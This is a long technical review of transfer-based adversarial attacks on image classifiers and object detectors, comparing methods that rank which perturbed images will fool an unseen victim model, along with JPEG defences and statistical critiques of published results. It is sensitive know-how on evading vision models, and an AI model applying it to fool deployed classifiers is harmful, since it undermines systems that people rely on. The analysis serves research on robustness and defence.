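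The test by Cai and colleagues used JPEG at quality 95, a very mild setting that offers little protection. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, measured an average of 3.80 bits per pixel at quality 95, 1.65 at quality 75 and 0.78 at quality 25. They attacked image classifiers with a ten-step gradient attack and a budget of 8. The attacker could see the classifier's parameters but ignored the compression. ResNet-50 labelled 4% of the attacked pictures correctly without a defence and 98% with JPEG at quality 25. The same compression raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 1% to 56%. For ResNet-50, only the two highest quality settings they tried, 75 and 95, left it vulnerable.

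Stronger compression would not necessarily stop an attacker who prepares for it. When Räber and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through the compression as well, accuracy at quality 25 dropped to 21% for ResNet-50 and 4% for the transformer. *DRIFT* (2026) found a weaker version of the same effect in attacks that used a visible patch, rather than a faint perturbation, against robot-control models. Compression at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but including JPEG in the PGD steps raised it to 28.7%.

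A zero-query attacker could do the same on the surrogate and could also measure the PSPM on compressed pictures, but would have to guess the victim's quality setting. Cai and colleagues tested neither step.

### How the attacks fail

Cai and colleagues show a few failures in detail, all with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, RetinaNet as the victim and a budget of 10.

In one photograph, the goal was to have a dog detected as a boat. ZQA-PSPM's plan was to keep a person's label unchanged and change the labels of the dog, a cat and a sofa to "boat". RetinaNet detected the sofa as a boat but no longer detected the dog or the cat. The remaining list, a person and a boat, was consistent, but the attack failed because the dog was not detected as a boat.

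An attack can succeed even if an object vanishes. Another attack that used feedback from the victim model on the same photograph turned the dog and the sofa into boats and made the person and the cat vanish. It counted as a success because the dog had the intended label and the check only covers objects that the detector reports. Losing a surrounding object can even help, because its label might have conflicted with the others.

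In another photograph, the attacker wanted a horse to be labelled a cat, but RetinaNet labelled it a sheep. This counted as a failure, although it would have counted as a success in an untargeted attack.

Cai and colleagues do not count how many failures came from vanished objects, wrong labels or rejected lists. Those counts would help explain the PSPM's small gain. Because the PSPM guides only the labels of the surrounding objects, it cannot directly prevent the main object from vanishing or taking the wrong label. If those two problems cause most failures, even perfect success rates for the surrounding objects would add little.

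## How can one finished adversarial image be scored before it is sent?

Levy and colleagues score each adversarial image after making it. They need only a few extra models to test it on, rather than a table of success rates like the PSPM.

*Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Elovici and Mirsky, 2022) tested the method on two image datasets, with surrogates that mostly had the same design as the victim. The revised version by Levy and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2024, used four datasets and surrogates that mostly differed from the victim.

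### Expected transferability

Levy and colleagues define expected transferability over the set F of all models that fit what the attacker knows about the victim. F is very large if the attacker knows only that the victim labels photographs. Also knowing the victim's design and training data makes F much smaller, but F still contains many models because training starts from random parameters.

The expected transferability of an adversarial image x′ with true label y is

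S(x′) = E[ f(x′) ≠ y ], with f drawn at random from F

The bracket equals 1 if model f gives the image any label other than y, and 0 otherwise. If 70% of the models in F would mislabel an altered panda, its expected transferability is 0.70. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) found it hard to predict whether the actual victim will mislabel a particular image, even when the models differ only in their random starting parameters.

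For a targeted attack, the bracket would check whether f(x′) is the target label. Levy and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks.

### Counting fooled models, or averaging their confidence

Nobody can test an image on every model in F. The attacker can test it on a small sample of them, F₀, and count how many it fools:

S(x′) ≈ (1/|F₀|) · Σⱼ [ fⱼ(x′) ≠ y ]

Levy and colleagues call this the approximate expected transferability.

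F₀ excludes the surrogate used to make the image, because success on that model predicts transfer poorly. In one experiment, the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-50s trained on the same photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. With a budget of 1, 98% of the adversarial images fooled the surrogate, but only about 20% fooled the victim.

The scoring models are slow to train (up to four days for one ResNet-50 on ImageNet), so Levy and colleagues use only three. The count, as a fraction of the three models, can then only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. An attacker who sorts thousands of images this way gets four large groups of tied images and has to pick at random within the top group.

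Their solution is to use each model's confidence instead of a yes or no. The heuristical expected transferability, or HET, is

S(x′) = (1/|F₀|) · Σⱼ ( 1 − σ_y(fⱼ(x′)) )

where σ_y(fⱼ(x′)) is the confidence that model j gives to the true label. The lower the models' confidence in "panda", the higher the score.

Suppose an attacker has made three altered versions of the panda photograph on one surrogate and tests them on three other models, B, C and D. The middle columns show each model's confidence in "panda". The numbers are invented.

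| Version | B | C | D | Models fooled | HET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2 of 3 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 2 of 3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 3 | 0.55 |

Versions 1 and 2 each fool B and C but not D, so they tie on the count. Version 1 has the higher HET score, which is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.20)/3, or 0.68.

HET can also change the order set by the count. Version 3 fools all three models, because each gives "gibbon" a confidence of 0.50, but it comes last under HET because each model came close to answering "panda". Whether it is the worst choice depends on the victim. An attacker could also sort by the count first and use confidence only to break ties, but Levy and colleagues did not test this variant.

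The attacker needs only the order of the HET scores. In the ResNet-50 experiment, HET ranked the images better than the count did, especially near the top of the list. A score of 0.68 does not mean a 68% chance of success, because a model's confidence can be badly wrong. In the original panda experiment, for example, the classifier gave "gibbon" 99.3% confidence.

Scoring also takes little compute once the models exist. Testing 25 versions of an image on three models takes 75 forward passes and no gradients, while making those versions with 10 to 20 steps of PGD takes 250 to 500 gradient computations.

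### Measuring a ranking by its top k

Levy and colleagues judge a ranking by its transferability at k, the share of the k highest-scoring images that fool the victim:

T_k = (1/k) · Σ [ f(x′) ≠ y ], summed over the top k images

If four of the top five images fool the victim, transferability at 5 is 80%. This is the share of sent images that succeed, not the chance that at least one does. When k equals the number of images in the list, every ranking gives the same result, which is the average success rate over all the images.

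A perfect ranking would put every successful image first. If a fraction p of all the images would succeed and the attacker sends the top fraction q of the list, the highest possible success rate among the images sent is p/q, or 100% if p is larger than q. For example, if 8% of all the images would succeed, at most 40% of those in the top fifth can succeed.

Levy and colleagues also recommend the measure to defenders. A defender who averages attack success over all images will underestimate an attacker who sends only the images most likely to succeed.

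### Scores that need only one surrogate

For comparison, Levy and colleagues adapted two simpler scores from earlier work. Neither looks at the adversarial image at all.

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues studied whether researchers' choice of test photographs affects their results. They attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs that seven models all labelled correctly. They made adversarial images on each model and tested them on the other six, which gave each photograph 42 chances to transfer. Averaged over three attack algorithms, 585 photographs transferred fewer than 5 times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times.

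For about half of the photographs, random noise or a change of contrast changed at least one model's answer, though the noise could be strong because the budget was 38. Transfers tended to succeed more often when the models had low confidence in the unaltered photograph. The correlation between low confidence and the number of successful transfers was 0.61 with PGD and 0.43 with an attack that smooths the gradient from step to step.

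The SoftMax score, 1 − σ_y(f′(x)), is based on this finding. Here x is the unaltered photograph, f′ is the surrogate used to make the perturbation, and σ_y is the softmax probability of the true class y. If the surrogate assigns a 60% probability to "panda" for a photograph of a panda, the photograph scores 0.40.

The other score is how much the surrogate's confidence changes when random noise is added to the unaltered photograph. It comes from *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective*, in which Zhu, Sun and Li found that adversarial versions of a picture transfer much better when a little noise is enough to make several models mislabel the original. They suggested that such pictures are unlike most of the training data, so models have not learned to handle them well.

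As defined, both scores depend only on the original photograph. They can help an attacker choose between the panda and another picture, but every perturbation of the panda gets the same score.

### Choosing which image to attack

The revised experiments cover ImageNet, CIFAR-10, about 30,000 chest X-rays and about 3,000 photographs of road signs. They use three convolutional architectures (DenseNet, EfficientNet and ResNet) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). Each of the five served as the surrogate against every architecture, including its own, which makes 25 pairings per dataset. Three other models did the scoring. The budget was 1 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for the other datasets.

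None of the scoring models shared the victim's architecture, except that a ViT of a different size helped score attacks on ViT. But the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same images, which helps the attacker.

Ranking by HET helped a great deal when the attacker could choose among all the test images, with one PGD perturbation for each. The table shows the average over the 25 pairings for each collection. Levy and colleagues did not publish these averages, which are calculated from their tables.

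| Images | Unranked | Top 20% by HET | Top 5% by HET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 33% | 88% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 65% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays | 42% | 82% | 95% |
| Road signs | 13% | 35% | 59% |

In five of the 25 pairings, the surrogate and victim belong to the same family, which makes the attacker's task easier. Without those pairings, the ImageNet success rate is 31% without ranking and 86% in the top-ranked fifth, so the gain doesn't depend on the attacker guessing the victim's design.

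The road-sign results are low partly because so few attacks worked. Even a perfect ranking would have averaged only 45% success in the top 20% of images and 74% in the top 5%. The road-sign results are also less precise. With ViT as the surrogate, the PGD success rates for the top 5% are all either 50% or 100%, which suggests that the top 5% contained only two images.

The CIFAR-10 tables have a different problem, which is that their results for individual victims conflict. With ViT as the surrogate, one table gives an unranked success rate of 77% against ViT and 8% against DenseNet, while another gives 6% and 71%. One table probably has the labels swapped. Averages over all the victims avoid this problem, but the CIFAR-10 results for any single victim are unreliable.

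HET also worked for two other attacks. On ImageNet, the top-ranked fifth of images transferred 88% of the time on average for PGD with gradient smoothing, the same as for plain PGD, and 91% for the one-step fast gradient sign method. The one-step attack did better than PGD in all 25 ImageNet pairings. The tables give a transfer rate without ranking only for PGD, so they don't show whether HET ranks the one-step images better or whether those images transfer more often regardless of ranking.

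The single-surrogate scores did poorly in these experiments. Levy and colleagues found that either score gave a useful ranking in only 45 of the 100 pairings, and then only for the first image on the list. The scores had done much better in the 2022 version, where the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18 networks. One-step attacks on CIFAR-10 fooled that victim 56% of the time without ranking. Among the top-ranked fifth of images, the rate was 88% with either single-surrogate score and 99.6% with HET. A single surrogate's uncertainty about a photograph seems to predict attack success well when the victim has the same design, but poorly for other victims.

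HET uses three models instead of one, as the SoftMax score does, and it tests the altered image instead of the original. Levy and colleagues did not run an intermediate test that averages three models' confidence on the original photograph. If that average ranked the images nearly as well as HET, then HET's ranking would mostly reflect which photographs are hard for every model to classify, and the attacker could rank them before making any perturbation.

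The best-known claim about the method, that ranking raises success from 20% to nearly 100%, is also about choosing images. In the 2022 version, it applied to ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The revised results show that large gains are also possible across network designs, but only for an attacker who doesn't mind which image fools the target.

### Choosing a perturbation for a fixed image

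For an attacker who has to alter one particular image, the clearest test is in the 2022 version. For each of 9,426 CIFAR-10 pictures, Levy, Elovici and Mirsky ran PGD five times on a ResNet-18 surrogate, picked one of the five results and tried it on eight ResNet-18 victims. These are the average success rates:

| How the attacker picks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.1% |
| Lowest confidence on the surrogate | 83.9% |
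| HET with three scoring models | 89.0% |
| Perfect choice | 94.6% |

(The original SoftMax score can't separate five versions of one picture, so the second row presumably uses the surrogate's confidence in the altered versions.)

HET added 7.9 percentage points out of a possible 13.5, a useful gain but far smaller than the gains from choosing images.

Even a perfect choice among the five attempts on a picture fails if all five fail. If the attempts succeeded independently, each with a probability of 81.1%, that would happen for about 2 of the 9,426 pictures. It happened for about 500 (5.4%). So the outcome depends heavily on the picture, which leaves fewer cases where the choice of perturbation matters.

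The results were similar when the victim had a different design, a wide ResNet: 81.5% with a random choice, 88.2% with HET and 94.6% with a perfect choice.

When the victim saved each picture as a JPEG before labelling it, HET was barely better than a random choice, succeeding 35.7% of the time against 35.4%. A perfect choice would have reached 63.4%. HET's success rose to 52.4% when the attacker applied random transformations of the same kind before scoring. An attacker who knows how the victim processes pictures should therefore score the processed version. Resizing had a similar but smaller effect. HET succeeded 37.0% of the time without the transformations and 44.2% with them, against 35.5% for a random choice.

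The revised version tests a larger choice of perturbations. Levy and colleagues took 100 images from each collection and made 25 or 27 perturbations of each image (the paper gives both numbers), varying the random start, the step size and the number of steps. They then sent the perturbed image with the highest score. They report the results in a chart without exact numbers and conclude that ranking improved transfer "modestly in many situations". The gain was largest when the surrogate happened to share the victim's design.

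Even some of that gain may not require scoring. The step size ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the number of steps from 10 to 20. A pixel value could therefore move by at most 1 from its random start in the weakest runs and by up to 6 in the strongest. A move of 6 would cross most of the range permitted by the budget of 4 used on three of the collections. If HET often picked the strongest runs, an attacker could get part of the same benefit by always using more steps, but the paper doesn't report which runs HET chose.

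### Why some perturbation results look much better

Two tables in the same part of the revised paper show far higher success rates, often 100%. Levy and colleagues present them as evidence that HET finds the most transferable perturbation for a given image. In the conclusion, they credit the method with "remarkable efficacy" for a single specific sample.

Levy and colleagues first chose the best perturbation for each of the 100 images, then ranked the images against each other and reported results for the top 5%, 10% and 20%. The high rates in their tables therefore combine the benefit of choosing a perturbation with the much larger benefit of choosing an image, which isn't available to an attacker who has to use a particular image.

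The earlier experiment, which used one perturbation for each image, lets us check how much the choice of perturbation contributed. These averages over the 25 pairings are again calculated from the published tables.

| Images | Top 20%, one perturbation each | Top 20%, best of about 25 | Top 5%, one perturbation each | Top 5%, best of about 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88% | 83% | 98% | 98% |
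| CIFAR-10 | 65% | 67% | 84% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 82% | 71% | 95% | 90% |
| Road signs | 35% | 24% | 59% | 46% |

The "best of about 25" columns show no clear advantage from choosing the best perturbation first, so that choice is probably not responsible for the high rates. The lower rates don't show that it did harm, because 100 images is a small sample and the two experiments used different images.

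The tables' upper bounds also support this. With ViT as the surrogate and EfficientNet as the victim, about 6 of the 100 road-sign images succeeded without ranking. A perfect ranking found an average of 5.6 successes in the top 20. A perfect attacker who could also choose any working perturbation for each image should have found more, unless an image's perturbations nearly always succeed or fail together. So either the upper bound covers only the order of the images, or choosing a perturbation could hardly have helped.

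The 100% rates are also very imprecise, because the top 5% of 100 images is only five images. If each image had a 55% chance of fooling the victim, all five would still succeed about 5% of the time. HET scored five out of five in 22 of the 25 pairings on ImageNet and in 14 of 25 on the chest X-rays. Each collection has only one set of 100 images, so the pairings probably share many of the same easy images and are not independent tests.

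The 90% in the X-ray row applies to an attacker who can look through 100 patients and tamper with the five easiest scans, not to one who has a single patient's scan. For the single scan, the evidence is the "modest" improvement in the chart and the 7.9-point gain from 2022, which was on a different kind of image. One of the researchers later co-wrote *PEAS* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024), which states that methods for ranking perturbations "see only modest gains".

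### Giving the score more to choose from

Avraham and Mirsky responded by changing the image as well as the perturbation. They found that versions of a picture that look the same to a person can differ a lot in how well their adversarial examples transfer. An attacker who must use a particular photograph may still be free to alter it slightly before running PGD, and so regain some of the advantage of choosing among images.

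The attacker can also make the candidates on different surrogates. Levy and colleagues made all the perturbations of an image on one surrogate, which may partly explain why they succeeded or failed together. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), adversarial examples made on one detector fooled another only 7% of the time on average with one attack and 20% with a second. But for nearly every input, an example from at least one of the other detectors worked. Finding that example took feedback from the victim, so the result is an upper limit on what a score like HET could achieve. The study did not test how close such a score would come.

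Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average several adversarial versions of an image instead of ranking them and keeping only the best. They report in *Adversarial Example Soups* that the average transfers better. The average always stays within the perturbation budget. For example, if every version keeps a pixel value within 8 of the original, so does their mean.

Extra surrogates can also help make the perturbation. Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, found that attacking more surrogates together, and more varied ones, reduces the error in transfer. An attacker with four models can make the image on one and score it on the other three, as Levy and colleagues do, or attack all four together and have none left for an independent test. Levy and colleagues did not compare the two options.

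*SCOOTER* (2025), a study of how people perceive adversarial images, describes an attack that makes each image on one group of models and tests it on a separate group to find the smallest perturbation budget that works. The attack uses the score to choose how strongly to alter an image rather than which version to send. Even so, tests with human viewers did not show that the images could pass for unaltered photographs.

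## Can anyone predict whether one particular perturbation will transfer?

In 2021, a year before the first ranking method appeared, Ziv Katzir and Yuval Elovici argued in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that attackers cannot predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer, and concluded that transfer attacks threaten real systems far less than most researchers believed. Elovici later co-wrote both versions of the ranking paper, which presents transfer attacks as a greater threat than before.

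### The case against prediction

Earlier studies measured the share of adversarial examples that transferred, which Katzir and Elovici say was usually between 30% and 70%. They object that an average is of little use to an attacker who must not fail. A state-sponsored spying operation may take years to prepare, and its planners want to stay anonymous and reuse their tools even if someone discovers the attack. Katzir and Elovici also use the airport example, in which the traveller would refuse even an 80% chance of success because of the 20% chance of detection.

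Their technical argument concerns decision boundaries, which are the borders between regions of possible pictures that a classifier labels differently. An altered panda photograph fools the surrogate if one of the surrogate's boundaries separates it from the original, and it transfers if one of the victim's boundaries does too. To predict transfer, the attacker therefore has to know where the victim's boundary runs near that particular photograph.

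The training algorithm determines the general shape of a network's decision boundaries, and the training data fix their position near the training pictures. But pictures have so many pixel values that most possible pictures are far from any training picture. Training does little to adjust the boundaries there, so their position depends largely on the network's random starting parameters. An attacker who learns the victim's design and obtains its training data still doesn't know those parameters.

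### The experiments

In their first experiment, Katzir and Elovici assumed the attacker knew everything about the victim except its parameters. They trained one convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as the surrogate. They then trained 100 victims with the surrogate's design and training data but different starting parameters. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 pictures and tried all 100,000 on every victim. The share of victims that an example fools is an estimate of its expected transferability.

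They repeated this with 100 pictures from CIFAR-10 and a larger network, VGG-19. To simulate an attacker who doesn't know the victim's design, they also tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees.

The table shows the untargeted results as fractions. "Spread" is the standard deviation of expected transferability, given first among the perturbations of one picture (averaged over pictures) and then among all the examples.

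| Pictures and victims | Mean | Spread within a picture | Overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural networks | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, neural networks | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| MNIST, random forests | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

When the victim also had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate, the mean fell to 0.02 for the MNIST networks and 0.23 for CIFAR-10.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is "local": it depends heavily on the original picture. A few MNIST pictures transferred often, but most transferred rarely or almost never. They also take a large spread as a sign that transfer is hard to predict, so they call the random forests even less predictable than the networks.

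### A large spread helps prediction

The overall spread shows how much the examples differ in expected transferability, and a ranking depends on such differences. If every CIFAR-10 example fooled exactly 36% of the victims, the spread would be zero and no score could separate good examples from bad ones. If 36% of the examples fooled every victim and the rest fooled none, the spread would take its largest possible value for that mean:

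√(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48

The attacker could then learn whether an example will transfer by testing it on any one model of the same kind. The measured spread of 0.45 is close to this maximum.

The published figures also show how much one such test would reveal. Let p be the share of victims that an example fools. If an example has fooled one randomly chosen victim, the probability that it fools another is

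E[p²] / E[p] = (spread² + mean²) / mean

For CIFAR-10, this is (0.45² + 0.36²)/0.36, or about 0.92. The next table gives the results for all three experiments, calculated here from the published means and spreads.

| Pictures and victims | Fools a second victim after fooling one | Fools a second victim after failing on one |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural networks | 49% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, neural networks | 92% | 4% |
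| MNIST, random forests | 93% | 21% |

An attacker with one spare model of the right kind could therefore forecast the CIFAR-10 results correctly about 94% of the time. That is far better than guessing, though the remaining risk would still deter the traveller at the airport. Katzir and Elovici had the data to run this test but did not report it.

The CIFAR-10 calculation relies on a published spread of 0.45, which means that most examples fool either nearly all the victims or nearly none. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that perfect transfer was "extremely rare". Both can be true if "perfect" means fooling all 100 victims, but otherwise either the spread or the statement is wrong.

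### Choosing a picture or choosing a perturbation

The spreads also limit how much an attacker can gain by choosing among perturbations. By a standard result in statistics, the best of n independent draws exceeds the mean by at most (n − 1)/√(2n − 1) standard deviations on average, or 4/3 of a standard deviation for five draws.

If an attacker knew the expected transferability of every MNIST example exactly, choosing the best of five perturbations of one picture would add at most 3 percentage points to the success rate against the neural networks (4/3 × 0.02). Choosing the best of five examples from different pictures could add up to 24 points (4/3 × 0.18). On CIFAR-10, the limits are 25 and 60 points. In practice, Levy and colleagues also found much larger gains from choosing images than from choosing perturbations.

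Under the CIFAR-10 limit of 25 points, an attacker who has to use a particular picture could still improve their results somewhat. In the targeted results, some pictures had a high median but a wide range, so some of their perturbations worked much better than others.

An attacker who knows a perturbation's expected transferability may still not know whether it will fool the actual victim. For example, two perturbations that each fool half of the possible victims may fool the same half or opposite halves. A perfect ranking by expected transferability would score them equally, so the attacker could not tell from it which, if either, would work on the actual victim.

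### Comparing two surrogates

The remaining experiment appears to be the strongest evidence against predicting transfer. Katzir and Elovici trained two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their starting parameters. They made a matching set of perturbations on each, using identical attack settings, and compared the results on 100 victim models. The results agreed in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones.

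Many of those agreements were on examples that fooled no victim. When Katzir and Elovici excluded these examples, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. They concluded that an attacker "cannot possibly" predict transfer from a surrogate in the laboratory.

The two untargeted percentages describe the same data. With 80% agreement, the two perturbations have different results in 200 of 1,000 comparisons. If the exclusion removed exactly the cases in which both failed, the other 800 must be about 726 shared failures and 74 shared successes, because 74 is 27% of the 274 comparisons that remain after the exclusion.

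If the 200 disagreements divide evenly, the first perturbation succeeds in 174 cases, and the second also succeeds in 74 of those, or 43%. When the first fails, the second succeeds only 12% of the time. So the results are related even here, though much less closely than the results of one perturbation on two victims. (These counts imply an average success rate of about 17%, half the rate in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment. The paper does not explain the difference.)

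More importantly, the experiment compares two different perturbations. It shows that an attacker who had started from another surrogate would have got a different transfer result. An attacker who uses HET tests a single, already made perturbation on several models. Low agreement between the two surrogates is therefore weak evidence about whether HET works.

### Perturbations that stop at the boundary

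All four experiments used a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that searches for the point on the decision boundary closest to the original picture. It starts with a binary search along the line between the original and a picture with another label, to find the point where the surrogate's classification changes. The attack then works out the direction of the boundary at that point, takes a small step and searches again. Katzir and Elovici chose it because it can produce many different perturbations of one picture, each very close to the surrogate's boundary.

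That choice makes transfer fragile, because the perturbation fails if the victim's boundary is even slightly farther from the original picture. PGD usually goes farther, because it keeps raising the loss after the surrogate's answer has changed.

Other work suggests that perturbations transfer more often when they go farther past the decision boundary. The attack in *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024) maximizes the surrogate's confidence in its wrong answer, because earlier research had found that such examples transfer more often. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) separates a perturbation's direction from its size, and points out that success rate alone does not measure how useful the surrogate's direction is. Against one victim, a white-box attack succeeded half the time with an average distortion of 0.19, while a black-box attack needed 9.7, so an attacker without the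 victim's gradient may have to go far beyond the nearest boundary.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also found that the attack method affected transfer among four networks, two of which had the same design but different random starts. With a budget of 16, the one-step attack transferred best, and an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label transferred worst. The 8% average on MNIST therefore applies to an attack that stops early, not to networks with different random starts in general.

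Stopping early doesn't explain every failure, though. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Levy and colleagues, most PGD examples still failed against a victim model with the same architecture as the surrogate. A stronger attack would probably have raised the averages that Katzir and Elovici found, but it would not have removed the dependence on random starting parameters.

### When the victim is a different kind of model

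The random-forest experiment is better evidence against being able to predict transfer. Examples' success rates on the neural networks and on the forests had a correlation of only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. An attacker who scored examples on neural networks would have learned very little about which ones fool a random forest.

The correlation may understate the relationship somewhat. Most examples fooled almost none of the neural networks, so their scores clustered near zero and could not reflect differences among the forests. The forests also agreed with one another fairly well (93% and 21% in the table). An attacker who suspected the victim was a random forest could train a few forests and use them for scoring.

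HET also worked when the surrogate and the victim had different designs, but all of those models were neural networks. The random forest results show how badly a score could predict transfer if none of the scoring models resembles the victim.

### Certainty or better odds

Both sides agree that an attacker can't be certain a particular perturbation will transfer. Levy and colleagues call a definite answer "impossible" for an attacker who doesn't know the victim, so they estimate a probability instead. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) notes that perturbations often fool every surrogate in a group, but that this doesn't guarantee they will fool an unseen victim.

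Katzir and Elovici think the traveller at the airport should give up on transfer attacks even if the odds can be improved, while Levy and colleagues think the traveller should pick the example most likely to work the first time.

Which advice is right depends on the stakes. Suppose success is worth G to the attacker, failure costs L, and the attack succeeds with probability p. An attacker who cares only about the average outcome should go ahead if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

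p > L / (G + L)

An attacker who loses four times as much from a failure as they gain from a success needs a success probability, p, above 80%. An attacker who loses 99 times as much needs p above 99%. Ranking matters when it raises p above the attacker's threshold. On ImageNet, choosing the top-ranked fifth of images raised the average success rate from 33% to 88%, which is enough for the first attacker but not for the second.

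An attacker who demands certainty would reject any estimate below 100%, but would also have to reject most other ways of getting through an airport, since those can fail too. Katzir and Elovici give no evidence about how much risk real attackers accept. Their conclusion that transfer is "not much of a threat to real-world systems" is also broader than their argument, which is that transfer attacks are a poor choice for people who can't risk failing. That argument doesn't cover someone who can send a thousand malware variants at little risk, because that attacker doesn't need to know which one will work.

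Defenders need probabilities too, because a 20% success rate can be a serious problem for a system that many people attack. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) argues that a company can't test its model against every possible surrogate. It proposes choosing at least one surrogate that responds to pictures much as the company's model does and at least one that responds quite differently, then estimating the risk from attacks made on these surrogates. The paper does not test the proposal experimentally.

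### Newer predictions

Several newer methods try to predict which original pictures are easy to attack. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) measured the smallest perturbation needed to change each of three networks' classification of a picture. They trained a small detector on each network's internal representation to recognise easily attacked pictures, then combined the detectors to predict which pictures would be easy to attack on a fourth network. The detectors did better than a score based on the networks' confidence.

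Raina and Gales distinguish pictures that are easy to attack on every model from those that are easy to attack only on the victim, because of its design or its particular training run. They expected the detectors to find the first kind but miss the second. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which extends the method to text, reports that the image experiments confirmed this. The second kind includes pictures that are easy to attack because of the victim's random start, the factor that Katzir and Elovici emphasised.

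In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that a picture tends to be easier to attack when few of its pixel values have a gradient of zero. Checking this requires only a surrogate's gradient.

In *OTI*, Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) score a picture without a classifier. They outline its main object, add up the strength of edges and texture inside the outline, and divide by the size of the picture. A low score means a small or faint object, such as a fish in murky water, and predicts an easier attack. They ranked 50,000 ImageNet pictures this way and attacked the lowest-scoring 10% with a budget of 10. On average, transfer attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than on randomly chosen pictures. For targeted attacks with a budget of 16, the gain was about 7 points.

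Some of the untargeted gain may come from pictures that the victim mislabels even without a perturbation, since small, faint objects are harder to recognise. Liang and colleagues count any wrong label on the attacked picture as a success and do not mention removing such pictures. Levy and colleagues did remove them before testing HET.

*Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (Dale, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) predicts transfer between pairs of models instead. Its method runs the same pictures through both models and compares their internal features. The similarity of these features had a correlation of 0.56 with transfer success. A zero-query attacker could not use this method on the victim, because it requires the victim's features for a whole set of pictures. It also gives one prediction for each pair of models, while the other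 three methods give one for each original picture, so none of the four can help an attacker choose between two perturbations of the same picture.

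## Why can a surrogate's estimate be wrong?

The PSPM and HET both estimate success using models the attacker holds. These estimates can be wrong for several reasons, and running more trials fixes only one of them.

### The gap between surrogate and victim

Cai and colleagues report that ZQA-PSPM, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and a budget of 50, fooled Faster R-CNN itself on 92.6% of the VOC test photographs and the other three detectors on 51.2% to 61.6%. An attacker who assumed the surrogate's rate applied to the other detectors would expect about one failure in 14 attempts but would get about six.

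The difference between the estimated and actual success rates could change an attacker's decision to attack. An attacker who loses four times as much from a failure as they gain from a success needs a success rate above 80% to expect a gain. The surrogate's estimate is above that threshold, but the attacker would succeed only 57% of the time on average.

A larger budget narrows the gap only slightly. The averages and gaps below are calculated from the published table.

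| Budget | Success on the surrogate | Average over three victims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 26.3% | 44.3 points |
| 20 | 88.2% | 49.6% | 38.6 points |
| 30 | 93.0% | 53.5% | 39.5 points |
| 40 | 92.0% | 53.9% | 38.1 points |
| 50 | 92.6% | 56.5% | 36.1 points |

An attack's success rate on its surrogate also doesn't show which surrogate is better. Attacks made on Libra R-CNN fooled it 92.2% of the time, and attacks made on Faster R-CNN fooled that detector at almost the same rate. But against RetinaNet, the attacks made on Faster R-CNN succeeded 51.2% of the time and those made on Libra R-CNN only 34.2%. Transfer rates also differ by direction. Attacks made on Faster R-CNN fooled Libra R-CNN 61.6% of the time, while attacks made on Libra R-CNN fooled Faster R-CNN 51.0% of the time. All four detectors learned from the same photographs, so different training data can't explain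 these gaps.

A gap between the surrogate's and the victim's success rates doesn't necessarily change which candidate is best. Suppose the PSPM gives "bus" a rate of 0.90 and "person" a rate of 0.50 for the television. If the victim's rates are 0.45 and 0.25, "bus" is still the better label. If they are 0.20 and 0.35, "person" is better, and choosing by the PSPM leads to the wrong label. Researchers could find out how often this happens by measuring the PSPM on two detectors and comparing the order of the labels in each row. Cai and colleagues did not report such a comparison, but the small gain they found from the PSPM suggests that the order at least partly carries over.

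### The optimizer's curse

Another error arises when the attacker picks the candidate with the highest estimate. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and the highest is more likely to be one that is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. Their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer’s curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

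The PSPM offers more options and so more room for luck. Suppose the attacker can change a cat's label to any of the 19 other VOC labels, and each change really works on the surrogate half the time. If the attacker estimates each rate from 50 runs, the standard error is about 0.071. The highest of 19 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 1.84 standard errors above the true value, so the winning estimate is about

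0.50 + 1.84 × 0.071 = 0.63

The attacker expects a 63% success rate but gets 50%, even on the surrogate. With 200 runs per label, the highest estimate would still average about 57%.

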